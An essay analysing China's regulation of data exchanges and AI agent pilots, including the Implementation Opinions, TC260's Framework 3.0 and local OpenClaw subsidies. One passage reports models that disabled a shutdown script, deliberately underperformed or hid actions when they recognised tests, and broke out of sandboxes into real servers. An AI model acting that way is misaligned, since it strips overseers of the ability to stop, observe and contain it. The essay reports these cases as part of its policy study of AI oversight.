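Some of the most important checks come from national law. Article 33 of the Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, requires any intermediary in a data sale to verify both parties' identities, keep records and have the seller explain where the data came from. The Personal Information Protection Law, which took effect later that year, sets the consent rules for personal data.

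Local governments had acted earlier. Guizhou passed the first local law on data trading in 2016, and two national standards on data trading carry codes from 2018 and 2019. A national standard also covers the security of data trading services, but it is only recommended. The early exchanges did little business despite these texts, and He and Arcesati still describe the trade before 2021 as lacking supervision.

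Data rights registration is the best example of a requirement that spread from local trials. The December 2022 policy distinguished the rights to hold data, process it and sell products made from it, and called for new ways to register them. Guiyang then issued a separate certificate for each of the three, and Shenzhen published detailed registration rules in July 2023. In July 2026 the National Data Administration issued national trial guidelines, under which reviewers examine how an applicant collected or processed its data. This sequence closely follows the cycle of central direction and local trial that Tsai and Lin described, but the guidelines do not yet bind companies as a law would.

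Newer standards are following a different order, in which national committees write the text first and pilots may then correct it. According to *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB* (Gao, 2025), the National Data Administration oversaw work on 48 national standards and technical documents in 2025 and organized pilots to test standards. A notice carried by SHEITC's *数据政策Digital Policy* invites organizations to test standards in six areas, including data anonymization. It also says the pilots should produce demonstration cases, which gives participants a reason to report that a standard works.

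### Why companies stay away

Zhang and Tian argue that the cost of proving that data is lawful is the first barrier to using an exchange. A small company selling one set of records may have to spend more on lawyers, auditors and technical work than the sale would bring in. If this is the main barrier, strict safety checks are driving trade away from the exchanges that apply them.

Light rules were not enough to create a market for data. The early exchanges had few checks, yet they attracted almost no trade. Volume grew after 2021, when the laws became stricter and the exchanges began to review products more closely. Government backing probably explains part of this growth, since state-owned companies and government agencies were among the main early users, and the reported figures may be partly inflated.

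Other difficulties would remain even if compliance were free. A buyer can't easily judge data without seeing it, but after seeing it may no longer need to pay. Many sales also require data prepared for one customer, so the two companies have to negotiate directly. Fu and Zheng write that "data trading does not necessarily need data trading centers." They point out that companies often exchange data as a small part of other business, and that the exchanges duplicate the work of existing intermediaries.

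Large technology companies also have reason to avoid the exchanges, because their data gives them an advantage over competitors. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission adds that these companies distrust state-led exchanges, especially since the government began cracking down on the industry in 2020.

Satellite images help to separate these explanations. Zhang and Tian note that companies trade them successfully outside the exchanges. The satellite's operator clearly owns the images, which rarely involve personal information, and a buyer can judge them by published measures such as resolution. Compliance is easy here, but so are checking quality and agreeing on a price. Compliance costs therefore probably keep some small sellers away, but they look like one obstacle among several. Relaxing the safety checks would probably not bring most of the trade onto the exchanges.

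### The five questions on and off the exchange

A direct sale between two companies avoids the exchange's review, but the law still applies. In 2022 regulators fined the ride-hailing company Didi 8 billion yuan for collecting personal information illegally, although no exchange was involved.

| Question | Trade through an exchange | Direct trade between companies |
|---|---|---|
| Did organizers require safety measures for entry? | Yes: proof of origin, identity checks and a compliance review | General data laws apply, usually without an outside review of the sale |
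| Did anyone measure safety during the trial? | Published figures count products and money, not leaks or misuse | There was no trial |
| Could a supervisor stop it? | Yes: an exchange can refuse a product or a transaction | Regulators can punish violations, often after the harm |
| Did anyone check safety at exit? | Exchanges have no fixed end date that would prompt a review | There was no exit |
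| Did the requirements pass into binding national rules? | Partly: origin, identity and record checks are law, but registration guidelines and security standards are not | The intermediary's duties do not apply if there is no intermediary |

The checks on origin and identity were added later, because the first wave of exchanges had run for six years before the national law took effect. In registration, safety was neither fully built in nor neglected. The exchanges have helped work out how to apply the law and may have improved the national guidelines, but there is little public evidence on whether their checks prevent harm.

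The central government can act firmly when a trial threatens its priorities. In June 2026 it halted approvals of new securities backed by data assets. Issuance had reached 20 billion yuan, and local governments' financing companies were using many of the securities to get around debt limits. The halt protected public finances and was unrelated to data leaks. Someone would have to count the leaks before the government could order a similar halt over privacy.

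### When most activity is outside the pilot

How much a pilot's rules can protect the public depends on how much activity the pilot covers and how well the rules work there. Suppose a share *s* of all activity takes place inside the pilot, and the rules prevent a share *e* of the incidents there. If activity inside and outside was equally risky before the rules, they prevent *s* × *e* of all incidents. If a fifth of activity is inside and the rules prevent 90 percent of incidents there, the total falls by 0.2 × 0.9, or 18 percent. If 2 percent of activity is inside, which was the exchanges' official share in 2021, the total falls by less than 2 percent.

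Stricter rules can even reduce total protection if they drive people away. If the rules that prevent 90 percent of incidents inside are so burdensome that half the users leave, only a tenth of all activity remains inside, and the rules prevent 9 percent of all incidents. Lighter rules that prevented 60 percent of incidents inside and kept the full fifth of activity there would prevent 12 percent of all incidents.

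The real effect could be even smaller, because careful organizations are more likely to volunteer for inspection. Someone selling stolen phone numbers will never apply for a review that a state electricity company with well-kept records can easily pass. But a pilot covering a tenth of activity could prevent more than a tenth of the harm if it covered the most dangerous part, such as agents that move large sums.

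Nobody has published incident rates comparing data sold on and off the exchanges, so the exchanges' record supports the calculation about coverage but cannot show how well the checks work. The inference from coverage also applies only to direct protection, and a small pilot may still be worthwhile if it produces a good rule that the central government applies to everyone.

For AI agents, the danger is that a city writes careful rules for the companies in its program while most people use agents they installed themselves. To avoid a similar gap, the 2022 data policy called for a system that covers trade both on and off the exchanges. The Data Security Law partly does this by placing duties on every intermediary, official exchange or not, but two companies can still avoid those duties by dealing directly. It is harder for an agent to pay a bill without a bank or payment service, so a national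 duty on those institutions to confirm unusual payments would cover even agents that had never joined a pilot, though it would not stop an agent from leaking its user's emails.

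## What national policy asks of agent pilots

In August 2025, before most of China's agent programs began, the State Council set a national adoption target under its "AI Plus" policy, which promotes AI across the economy and public services. Adoption of new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications should exceed 70 percent by 2027. The Implementation Opinions are a concrete measure for carrying out that policy, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026). A city that starts an agent pilot therefore already knows that its superiors care about the adoption rate.

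The CAC's wording leaves unclear whether the 70 percent target refers to people, households or companies, and it counts devices together with agents. A city could move much closer to the target if residents replaced their old phones with models that have a built-in assistant. Someone who asks that assistant about the weather might count the same as someone whose agent pays her bills. The CAC gives no accompanying safety figure, such as a limit on wrong payments.

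The deadline also leaves little time for binding rules. The mandatory standard for driver assistance took two to three years from the start of work to taking effect. If work on a similar standard for agents had begun in May 2026 and moved at the same pace, it would bind developers in 2028 or 2029. Until such a standard takes effect, pilots will have to rely on existing law, voluntary standards and any conditions their organizers add.

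### Which decisions belong to the user

The Implementation Opinions have 38 clauses, and clause 6 covers what an agent may decide. In Geopolitechs' translation, it separates decisions that only the user can make, decisions that need the user's authorization, and decisions the agent can make by itself. In the electricity bill example, only the user might be able to link a new bank account, the agent might need authorization to pay the bill, and it might be free to read the bill and note the due date.

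That sorting is only an illustration, because clause 6 does not assign any particular action to a class or specify whether a regulator, a standards committee or the developer should do so. A developer that assigns the classes itself could put small payments among the agent's own decisions and still claim to follow the policy. "Authorization" is equally open to interpretation, since the clause does not require separate approval for each payment.

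Users also keep the right to know what the agent is doing and the final say over it, even when it acts by itself. The developer of a payment agent would therefore have to notify the user before the agent sends money or give her a way to get it back. An agent that pays bills overnight and reports in the morning would not meet this requirement unless she could reverse the payments.

Clause 7 calls for built-in rules and "guardrails," software checks that block forbidden actions, to govern an agent's behavior while it works. For important uses, it suggests exploring blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter, to make an agent's actions traceable. Clauses 8 to 10 add protection against attacks, checks on the outside tools an agent calls, and joint review by people and machines to intercept dangerous actions.

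Most of the six safety requirements described earlier appear somewhere in the Opinions, but the strength of the wording varies a lot.

| Safety requirement | Closest match in the Implementation Opinions | How firm is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Limited permissions | Clause 6: an agent must stay within what the user authorized | Firm, but with no technical detail |
| User confirmation | Clause 6: some decisions need the user's authorization | Firm in principle, but no list of decisions |
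| Logs | Clause 7: traceable records in important uses | Weak: "explore" |
| Interruption | Clauses 2 and 10: tools to block an agent and recover from what it did | Moderate: "develop" and "strengthen" |
| Isolation | No clause names it; clause 8 covers permissions and attack detection | Weak: mainly research |
| Incident reporting | Clause 9: shared warnings about faulty tools and components | Weak: "explore" |

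Words like "explore" suit a technology that changes quickly, since a rule that required a particular logging method in 2026 might be obsolete by 2028. But inspectors have nothing to check, because a company that has spent two years exploring activity logs without keeping any has complied as fully as one that keeps them.

### Testing for some agents, self-assessment for others

Clause 11 largely determines how much a company has to prove. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the CAC and other relevant regulators decide where companies may use agents and are to apply measures such as filing (registering a product with the authorities), testing and recalls. For lower-risk uses such as entertainment and office work, the policy relies on companies' own assessments, information reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation.

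Recalling an AI agent is easier than recalling a car if the agent runs on the company's servers, because the company can switch off the faulty version for everyone at once. It is harder if customers have installed copies on their own machines.

Clauses 15 to 33 describe 19 areas where officials want to see agents: two in research, five in industrial development, three in consumption, four in public welfare and five in social governance. Some are plainly sensitive, such as hospital agents that reason about diagnoses, court agents that review evidence, and robots that handle hazardous materials. Others could be considered sensitive or not.

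The bill-paying agent is hard to classify. Clause 21, on financial services, covers agents that help banks spot fraud and bad loans. Bill payment instead falls under clause 22, on phones and other devices, along with online shopping, navigation and office work. Clause 11 lists office work as a lower-risk field. A regulator could treat a payment agent as a sensitive financial product or as an everyday convenience, and that choice could determine whether anyone outside the company tests it. Clause 3 does not settle this, because it supports mandatory standards in sectors such as health care, transport, media and public security but does not mention finance. If regulators treat payment agents as a convenience, the agents could spread nationwide under voluntary standards, as driver assistance did.

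Clause 12 encourages outside testing and the mutual recognition of results. Recognition would save a developer from repeating the same test in thirty cities. It could also spread the effects of positive selection nationwide, if a certificate from a rich pilot city allowed an agent to be used in poorer places without a new test.

### The clause on pilots

Clause 37 calls for pilots in industrial clusters, major industries and priority areas. It also encourages officials to open important settings to agents, bring new technology to market more efficiently and share industry data for training. It sets no conditions for entry and doesn't require incidents to be counted or a pilot to be checked before it expands. The clause is in the part on building an innovation ecosystem, between clauses on foreign markets and software stores for agents. The duties on permissions, behavior and testing are in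 clauses 6 to 12, under the security heading.

There is probably no legal gap here, because the general duties cover every agent, including those in pilots, and did not need repeating. The opening principles make safety a baseline for research, deployment and commercialization, and the part on the 19 areas calls for "steady and prudent" deployment. Many pilots in major industries would also count as uses in "key industries" under clause 11, so filing and testing should apply to them.

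A city industry bureau that has to write a plan for agents may turn to clause 37, the document's clause on pilots, and leave security to the local cyberspace office. If the bureau copies the clause closely, as the findings of Luo and colleagues suggest it might, its plan will have goals for demonstration and sales but no safety test.

The lawyer's reading fits the text better, because the opening principles are hard to explain if the drafters meant to exempt pilots. But the official's reading may be a better forecast of what happens in cities, because the incentives Wang and Yang documented reward a successful trial, and clause 37 describes success in terms of examples and commercial results.

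Much will depend on how the central government evaluates the pilots. The last part of the Opinions calls for indicators of agent development, to be monitored and regularly adjusted. Officials will have a reason to look for wrong payments if the indicators include the number per million tasks. If the indicators cover only users, products and revenue, the results will be like the robotaxi mileage figures, showing how much the technology is used but not how safe it is.

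The national five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 separates the two subjects in a similar way. Fu, Chang and Su (2026), in *智能之治*, quote a sentence from the plan that mentions regulatory sandboxes alongside quick and convenient market entry for new kinds of business. The plan calls for a system to manage AI risks over a product's whole life in a different sentence.

### What took effect on July 15, 2026

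The Implementation Opinions contain no effective date and no section on penalties. Clause 14 comes closest to a sanction. It proposes voluntary credit ratings for companies and lawful discipline for conduct such as false advertising or hiding defects. To punish an agent's developer, regulators have to rely on other laws. Some secondary accounts overstate the Opinions' force. *China activates world's first national AI agent governance framework* (Nair, 2026) describes them as one of two binding regulations that China activated on July 15, 2026.

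The rules that did take effect that day were interim measures on human-like AI services. Five government bodies had issued them on April 10: the three that issued the Opinions, the Ministry of Public Security and SAMR. This overlap may explain some of the confusion. The measures cover services that provide continuing emotional interaction by imitating a person's character, thinking and way of talking, such as virtual companions, so they do not apply to an agent that only pays bills. Zhen (2026) explains in *元宝、豆包、千问下线智能体功能，AI拟人互动新规将施行* that they exempt customer service, work assistants, education and research tools that do not involve such interaction.

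The measures are much more specific than the Opinions for the services they cover. A provider must assess safety and report to the provincial cyberspace office when it launches a service, when new technology changes the service significantly, and when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. App stores must check that the assessments and filings exist. Providers may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors, and they need a guardian's consent to offer children under 14 any other human-like service.

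These measures therefore require a safety assessment when a provider launches a companion that only talks, but not when it launches a work assistant that can spend money. The measures are reasonable, since emotional dependence is a real risk, especially for children. But regulators wrote binding duties for one kind of conversational software before writing similar ones for software that takes actions.

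In early July, two of China's best-known AI apps, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qianwen, announced that they would remove their "agent" features on July 15. Tencent's Yuanbao had already removed its own on June 30. The announcements could be misread as a retreat from AI agents, partly because of the word *zhinengti* ("agent"). Lü (2026), in *豆包、千问同步下线智能体功能*, explains that the features mainly let users create characters to chat with, unlike agents that plan tasks and use tools. Zhen reports that the apps also offered some practical tools and withdrew those along with the characters.

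Doubao attributed the removal to a product adjustment and did not cite the new measures, but the timing makes them the most likely reason. Millions of user-made characters would be hard to review, and according to Lü, regulators had not yet published detailed standards for the measures' graded supervision. Shanghai's cyberspace office had also just announced the removal of more than 14,000 agents that broke the rules, including some that made fake nude images. National Business Daily's *突发！豆包、千问：将下线智能体功能* (2026) reports that the office had also briefed nearly a hundred platforms on the measures.

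There was also a commercial motive. Wallstreetcn's *豆包、千问：将下线智能体功能* (2026) points out that chat characters use a lot of computing power and earn little. On June 3, a month before the announcement, Alibaba had opened its Qianwen app to outside companies' agents, and brands including KFC and China Eastern Airlines were already testing services there. Alibaba was expanding its use of agents that complete tasks while removing companion agents.

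The episode suggests that companies respond quickly to a binding rule with a fixed date, even before its details are clear. It also shows that the response can be crude. Some users complained that they had lost companions they had talked to for a long time, and suggested identity checks to protect minors. ByteDance directed Doubao's users to another of its apps, Maoxiang, where they could create new characters.

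### Room for error in Framework 3.0

TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, gave agents much more attention in the third version of its general guidance on AI risk, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). It released the framework on September 14 under the CAC's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework is not mandatory, but regulators may use it as a benchmark, the law scholar Wen Yuheng explains in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

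Under its first principle, officials should actively use regulatory sandboxes so that people working on new technology can make mistakes and correct them. Officials should also hold to a safety baseline and act promptly on risks to the public, national security or human survival. In a trial of payment agents, room for mistakes could mean letting a company fix a confusing confirmation screen without being fined. Customers need separate protection, such as China Construction Bank's promise to cover losses that its lobby robot causes.

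TC260's framework devotes far more space to agent risk in general than to running a sandbox. Section 4.3, on a "flexible, dynamic, and controllable" sandbox mechanism, takes up about a page in the Chinese text. Appendix 2, on managing agent risks, runs to nine pages and is by far the longest of the three appendices. A pilot's organizers could use the appendix as a checklist for entry or exit, but the framework is voluntary, so they don't have to.

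TC260 sorts the risks of agents into four groups. An agent may have excessive permissions or act under a stolen identity. It may misunderstand its task, or an attacker may change its goal. The tools it calls may be faulty or poisoned. Its memory may hold sensitive or false information. For example, an agent could store a criminal's account number from a false bill and use it again the next month. A trial that ran for a few weeks and tested each payment separately could miss this.

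A boxed passage in the framework that is especially relevant to pilots cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to finish a task. Other models recognized that they were being tested, then deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done. Some broke out of an isolated test environment and into real systems to improve their scores. Ifeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026) cites an Associated Press report of one such break-in, in which an OpenAI model entered servers belonging to the AI platform Hugging Face.

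A supervised trial works only if its organizers can stop the product, see how it normally behaves and keep it within set limits. The behaviors in the box would prevent all three. They involved individual models, so they do not show that ordinary payment agents act this way. Still, organizers who never test the stop button during a pilot have no evidence that it works.

The passage also complicates a view that Geopolitechs described in May. Many Chinese experts then thought that fears of agents escaping control assumed that agents had unlimited resources and permissions. In their view, people could still restrict an agent's computing power, credit and access, or shut it down. Some of these limits are more secure than others. An agent may be able to alter a shutdown script on the machine where it runs, but changing a spending limit that a bank enforces on its own computers would be harder.

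Testing still lags behind these concerns. In China National Radio's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped draft the framework, described a system that combines companies' own assessments, outside verification and spot checks by regulators. But Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical center of the CAC, acknowledged in the same report that regular professional testing of safety guardrails was still lacking. Clause 11 of the Implementation Opinions relies on testing to keep dangerous agents out of sensitive sectors, so this shortage weakens one of its main safeguards. A pilot could help by trying out test methods as well as products.

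National officials have since linked sandboxes more closely to duties on companies. On November 3, Wang Ruomeng, an NDRC official, announced that the government would speed up work on AI legislation and introduce regulatory sandboxes for particular industries. Companies would get transition periods to ease compliance. Ifeng reports that developers and operators would also have to manage risks more strictly and disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. This disclosure duty would strengthen one of the weakest parts of the Opinions, which go no further on incident reporting than exploring shared warnings. The duty has only been announced so far, and its value will depend on whether the law defines an incident and sets a deadline for reporting it.

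### The industry pledges

Clause 13 of the Opinions encourages industry associations and large companies to write their own rules, and they did so within months. In July 2026, the China Internet Association released a pact on how AI agents should collect, process and use personal information. The first signatories were Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance's cloud service Volcengine and 27 other companies, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026). Data protection is a good subject for a pact because customers cannot punish companies for leaks they don't see. For the same reason, a promise to protect data gives little protection unless someone inspects what the agents send out.

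A broader pledge followed on November 4 at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, eastern China. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under MIIT, led it, and the 20 founding organizations included Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi. Four of the pledge's eight commitments concern safety in some form: systems for establishing trust in agents, stronger security, better internal governance, and protection of users' privacy and rights. The other four cover connecting agents, making different companies' systems compatible, spreading agents through industry, and giving more people access to them.

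The companies promised to take the lead in carrying out these commitments and to accept oversight by industry associations and the public, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026). The article reports no error limits, deadlines or penalties. China Construction Bank had to make more specific commitments to put a robot in two branches. The pledge could still be useful if the signatories published their incident figures, since the public cannot oversee failures it doesn't know about. One drawback is that the institute leading the pledge belongs to a ministry that also promotes the industry.

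## Local programs that promote agents

In one week of March 2026, two months before the Implementation Opinions appeared, six Chinese districts published draft plans to pay companies for using or building on an agent called OpenClaw. OpenClaw is a free, open-source program by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger that can run commands, open files and control a web browser on its user's computer. National cybersecurity bodies warned people about its risks that same week.

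### How OpenClaw works and how it spread

People usually control OpenClaw through a chat app such as WeChat. According to a deployment guide from the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), a Chinese industry body, a gateway checks who sent a message and passes it to the agent, where a language model breaks the task into steps. The agent carries out each step with its tools, looks at the result and adjusts its plan. Users can add "skills," packages that outside developers write to connect the agent to more services.

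With access to a user's email and payment accounts, OpenClaw can read private data, send information to outsiders and open messages from strangers. One researcher called this combination a "lethal trifecta," according to The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026). This access would be enough for the false electricity bill described earlier to work. The article also mentions a user whose agent sent hundreds of unwanted messages after it got access to iMessage.

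OpenClaw came out in November 2025, and by early March it was a craze in China, where people call it "the lobster" after its logo. On March 6, hundreds of people lined up outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen for free help installing it (EyeShenzhen, 2026). Tencent, Alibaba and several smaller companies released their own versions with one-click installation. China reportedly overtook the United States in users, according to China Policy's *China's OpenClaw boom*, but by September 1 the United States had more copies running, according to *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China* (Capelouto, 2026). Interest in agents generally has held up better. A late-November Xinhua report, published by The Express Tribune as *AI agents clock in at Chinese farms, factories, firms* (2026), still credits OpenClaw with fueling a boom in workplace agents.

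### What the districts offered to pay for

Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, moved first, on March 7. Its plan combined support for OpenClaw with support for "one-person companies," whose founders use AI to handle everything from product development to marketing. The draft, Longgang District government's *深圳市龙岗区支持OpenClaw&OPC发展的若干措施* (2026), has ten measures and would run for three years. The main payments for agents are:

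- subsidies for platforms that install OpenClaw free of charge in "lobster service zones";
- up to 2 million yuan (about $290,000) for developers who contribute important code, publish skills for local industries or connect the agent to robots;
- vouchers covering up to 40 percent of what a company spends on buying or building an agent, to a maximum of 2 million yuan a year;
- 30 percent of the cost of selected demonstration projects, up to 1 million yuan;
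- 30 percent off "lobster boxes," storage devices sold with the agent ready to use.

Young companies could also get free computing power for three months, cheap offices and as much as 10 million yuan of equity investment.

The draft contains no safety condition for any of the payments for agents. Officials would choose demonstration projects that are innovative and work well. For a separate set of larger awards, they would consider technical innovation, marketing, results and potential for growth. If a company spent 1 million yuan on an agent that pays invoices, it could receive up to 400,000 yuan whether or not the agent asked for approval before sending money. The company could probably count a security test as part of the project's cost, so the subsidy doesn't discourage testing, but a company that skipped the test would also qualify.

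Wuxi's high-tech zone followed with a draft policy on March 9. It has 12 measures and offers up to 5 million yuan for technical breakthroughs in areas such as robots and automated inspection (Cang, 2026, *Wuxi High-Tech Zone launches supportive policies for OpenClaw project*). Changshu, a smaller city in the same province, and the Hefei High-Tech Zone in Anhui province published drafts within days. Districts of Hangzhou and Nanjing published theirs next.

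In *China's OpenClaw push*, Cheng (2026) writes that the local offers looked nearly identical, so the districts competed mainly on the size of their subsidies. Cheng also saw that high-tech zones, which used to count the companies and workers they attracted, were now bidding for active agents and computing use. Beijing and Shanghai had issued no incentives specifically for OpenClaw by late March. According to China Policy, the central government had no unified policy and seemed to be tacitly allowing local experiments. The initiative therefore came from local governments, as in Heilmann's original model, although the districts were acting under the national AI Plus policy.

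Other local programs support agents as part of a broader package. Elsewhere in Shenzhen, the Qianhai Authority's *前海OPC社区配套支持措施* offers one-person companies a free trial of up to three months on a platform that includes OpenClaw. In central Beijing, the Dongcheng District government's draft *东城区关于支持OPC高质量发展的若干措施* would pay half of a one-person company's computing or model costs, up to 1 million yuan, if the company uses AI tools such as models and agents for research or business.

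### The official warnings

MIIT issued a security alert on March 8, the day after Longgang published its draft. The ministry's monitoring platform had found that some copies of OpenClaw had high-risk settings that could lead to cyberattacks and data leaks. On March 10 the national cyber emergency center warned that the program's default security was weak, according to TechNode's *China cyber emergency center flags security risks in AI agent OpenClaw* (2026). Attackers could steal passwords or plant malicious plug-ins, and the agent could delete data by accident.

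Around the same time, government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices against installing OpenClaw on office devices, according to unnamed people cited in a Bloomberg report carried by The Star. Some employees could not install it even on personal phones that used the company's network, while other notices only required prior approval. Several organizations told staff to report existing installations for checks and possible removal. The central bank also warned about AI in finance, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*.

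On March 11, MIIT's vulnerability platform published "six dos and six don'ts" for users. It advises them to give the agent only the access a task needs, never run it from an administrator account, and preferably keep it in a separate virtual machine. It also advises them to confirm important actions such as deleting files or sending data, keep detailed logs turned on, and refuse any skill that prompts them for a password. For financial trading, the platform also recommends human review and an emergency cutoff, because a faulty agent could otherwise keep placing orders.

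This advice covers five of the six safety requirements described earlier. It leaves out incident reporting. Users should follow official warnings, but they aren't told to report what went wrong on their own machines. Under AIIA's guide, providers should promptly report software vulnerabilities to a ministry database, which partly fills this gap. But a vulnerability is a weakness that someone might exploit, so a provider could report every one it finds without reporting that a customer lost money.

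On March 22 the emergency center and the Cyber Security Association of China issued further guidance, advising ordinary users to install OpenClaw on dedicated devices or virtual machines, according to China Daily's *China releases OpenClaw security guidance for users, developers* (2026). TC260 opened a draft practice guide for comment on March 31, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity standard practice guidelines for deployment and use of openclaw-type intelligent agents* (2026). The emergency center issued another advisory on April 17, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team issued advisory* (2026).

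The state was strictest about its own computers, where it could forbid a program as an employer, but practice varied even there. Futian, another Shenzhen district, deployed a "Government Lobster" on the government's external network. A representative of the company behind it told Shenzhen Government Online that existing cloud security protected the system. A research center under Shenzhen's health commission held a training session on OpenClaw, according to The Standard's *China's Shenzhen backs OpenClaw AI with subsidies despite Beijing's security concerns*.

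### Whether the warnings changed the subsidies

The Wuxi draft differs from Longgang's in having a section on security, which is described in a Xinhua round-up of the local drafts. This difference fits the timing of the first March alert. Under the Wuxi draft, anyone deploying OpenClaw would need a certificate showing that it works with Chinese hardware and software. Cloud platforms offering the agent would have to limit its permissions, block it from sensitive folders and hold regular drills against attacks.

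Wuxi officials are unlikely to have written this 12-measure plan in response to MIIT's alert, which came only one day before the plan was published. Regulators and state media had also raised concerns before March. Of the plan's conditions, the limits on permissions could stop a hijacked agent from reading a customer's files, while the certificate mainly reduces dependence on foreign suppliers.

Changshu's draft subsidizes safety checks instead of requiring them. It would pay companies that certify the security of OpenClaw skills, based on the scale and quality of their work each year. This could help users, who often can't judge a skill's code. But Changshu would need to measure quality carefully, because a certifier paid for volume could earn more by approving skills quickly.

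Longgang's consultation ran until April 6, so its officials had most of the warnings before they had to settle the final terms. They could have adopted Wuxi's conditions almost word for word, but the drafts cannot show whether they did. To judge the warnings' influence fairly, one would need to compare each district's draft with the version it adopted and the grants it paid.

There is better evidence that the craze influenced national policy. When the Implementation Opinions came out in May, People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, explained the timing in a commentary. It said that wide use of OpenClaw and similar agents in 2026 had exposed risks, including that people could use instructions to trick agents into launching cyberattacks. The commentary suggests that mass use outside any formal trial helped put agent safety on the national agenda. However, it doesn't describe how the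 Opinions were drafted, and officials had probably started work on them before March.

### Chongqing's 90 percent target

Chongqing, a southwestern municipality that ranks as a province, issued a five-year AI plan on July 31 with both adoption and safety targets. The Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026) aims for over 90 percent adoption of new smart devices, agents and similar applications by 2030. This repeats the national AI Plus goal for 2030, which follows a 70 percent target for 2027. The city gives no starting figure for 2025, and like the national policy, it counts devices together with agents.

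The plan has 13 numerical targets. Eleven of them, including the adoption rate, are "expected," which in Chinese planning means officials hope to reach them largely through the market. The other two, both about safety, are "binding," which normally commits the government itself to meeting them. By 2030, illegal information should make up no more than 5 percent of training data, and at least 90 percent of what models generate should pass a content check. A note under the targets weakens this distinction a little by describing all 13 as guidance and a reference for policy.

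Chongqing made its safety targets the binding ones, which is encouraging, but both cover only what a model reads and writes. If a payment agent sends money to the wrong company and then writes a polite, accurate receipt, the receipt would pass the content check. Chongqing could therefore meet both targets even if wrong payments increased every year.

The plan's safety chapter addresses the risks of agents more directly. The city intends to control entry strictly for high-risk uses and to be more tolerant of low-risk ones. It will explore limits on the behavior of highly autonomous agents, set up a regulatory sandbox, and build an emergency cutoff with "one-button control." Some passages, such as those on built-in rules for agents and on penalties for hiding defects, closely resemble the Implementation Opinions. That fits the copying of central policy that Luo and colleagues measured, and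 here the city copied safety language as well as the adoption target.

Chongqing also plans a public platform to test agents on six abilities, including security, and certify them by grade. This could ease the national shortage of professional testing. The value of a grade would depend on whether companies need one before deploying an agent in a hospital or a bank, and the plan does not require one. The plan includes a midterm and a final review, so officials will have a chance to add a target for limiting harmful actions before 2030.

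### Training robots in real workplaces

A national program for humanoid robots sets targets for a much shorter period. It places robots in factories and other workplaces to practice real tasks. Provincial industry departments and large state-owned groups report their plans on a standard form, which the Beijing government has published. Each organization lists the workplace, task, technical requirements and number of robots it aims to deploy by November 2026.

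Its sample entry describes a factory that tests electric battery packs. Workers there risk injury from electric arcs when they plug in and remove connectors that carry several hundred volts. The robot should identify the parts correctly at least 98 percent of the time, place the plug within half a millimeter, finish within 15 seconds and succeed in at least 99 percent of attempts. The target is ten robots.

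At 15 seconds per attempt, one robot would make 1,920 attempts in an eight-hour shift. With a 99 percent success rate, it would fail about 19 times per shift, and ten robots would fail about 190 times. Most failures might be harmless, for example if the plug misses the socket and the robot tries again, but a few could damage a live connector or endanger a technician who comes to help. The form has no field that separates harmless failures from harmful ones, and none for injuries, emergency stops or human interventions.

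The robot improves safety by keeping people away from high-voltage plugs, and the sample entry gives this as a reason for using it. The organizers may also set safety duties in the notice that accompanies the form, and ordinary workplace safety law still applies. But the form that local officials will fill in focuses on precision, efficiency, reliability and the number of robots. The instructions allow other measurable requirements to be added, so a careful factory could list a maximum number of emergency stops.

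### Pilots inside banks, factories and government offices

Many agent pilots take place inside a single organization. AIIA's guide reports trial deployments of OpenClaw-type agents in finance, manufacturing and government, guided by the principles of private installation, isolation from outside networks and minimal permissions. For example, a bank might use an agent that runs on the bank's servers, reads loan applications and drafts recommendations, but cannot reach the internet or move money.

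The guide turns these principles into a checklist for the whole life of an agent. Before launch, the organization should work out how much damage a mistake could do and leave high-risk tools switched off by default. A person must confirm transfers of funds, changes to important files and the release of sensitive data. Staff should review permissions every month or quarter, and a named security administrator should have steps ready for shutting the agent down, canceling its passwords and cutting off the machine it runs on. When the organization retires the agent, it should test that the old passwords no longer work. It should keep important logs for at least six months.

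These rules are much more precise than most of the Implementation Opinions, and an inspector could check whether an organization follows them. But organizations check their own compliance, and the guide sets no penalty for marking an item as done without doing it. Tencent's cloud business, Baidu and Huawei helped write the guide and also sell the technology. The guide acknowledges that some organizations running trials have incomplete controls and unclear lines of responsibility.

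The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which led the November pledge, and the security firm 360 published a report on enterprise agents in June 2026. *企业级智能体技术与应用研究报告* (2026) recommends access rules based on each agent's role, a record of every action, and a system that blocks risky operations and calls in a person. It also advises developers to limit the number of steps an agent can take on one task, to prevent endless loops.

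Its case studies are mostly about efficiency. Two accounts supplied by 360 describe an unnamed bank and an unnamed city. The bank, which lends to small businesses, used an agent for the first review of loan applications and cut approval time from seven days to three. Its customer service agent reduced the work of human staff by 15 percent and raised satisfaction by 20 percent. In the city, officials who needed personnel or financial data got answers in five minutes instead of two hours.

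None of these figures shows how often the agents were wrong. A faster loan decision helps a shopkeeper who deserves credit, but the earlier research on financial technology found that banks competing for customers can lend too much. To judge the loan agent, the bank would have to compare defaults on loans approved before and after it started using the agent, and check how often staff overruled the agent. The report recommends testing agents for accuracy, performance under heavy use and resistance to attack. It also notes that finance has almost no tolerance for errors, and that it is hard to say who is responsible when an agent completes an irreversible payment.

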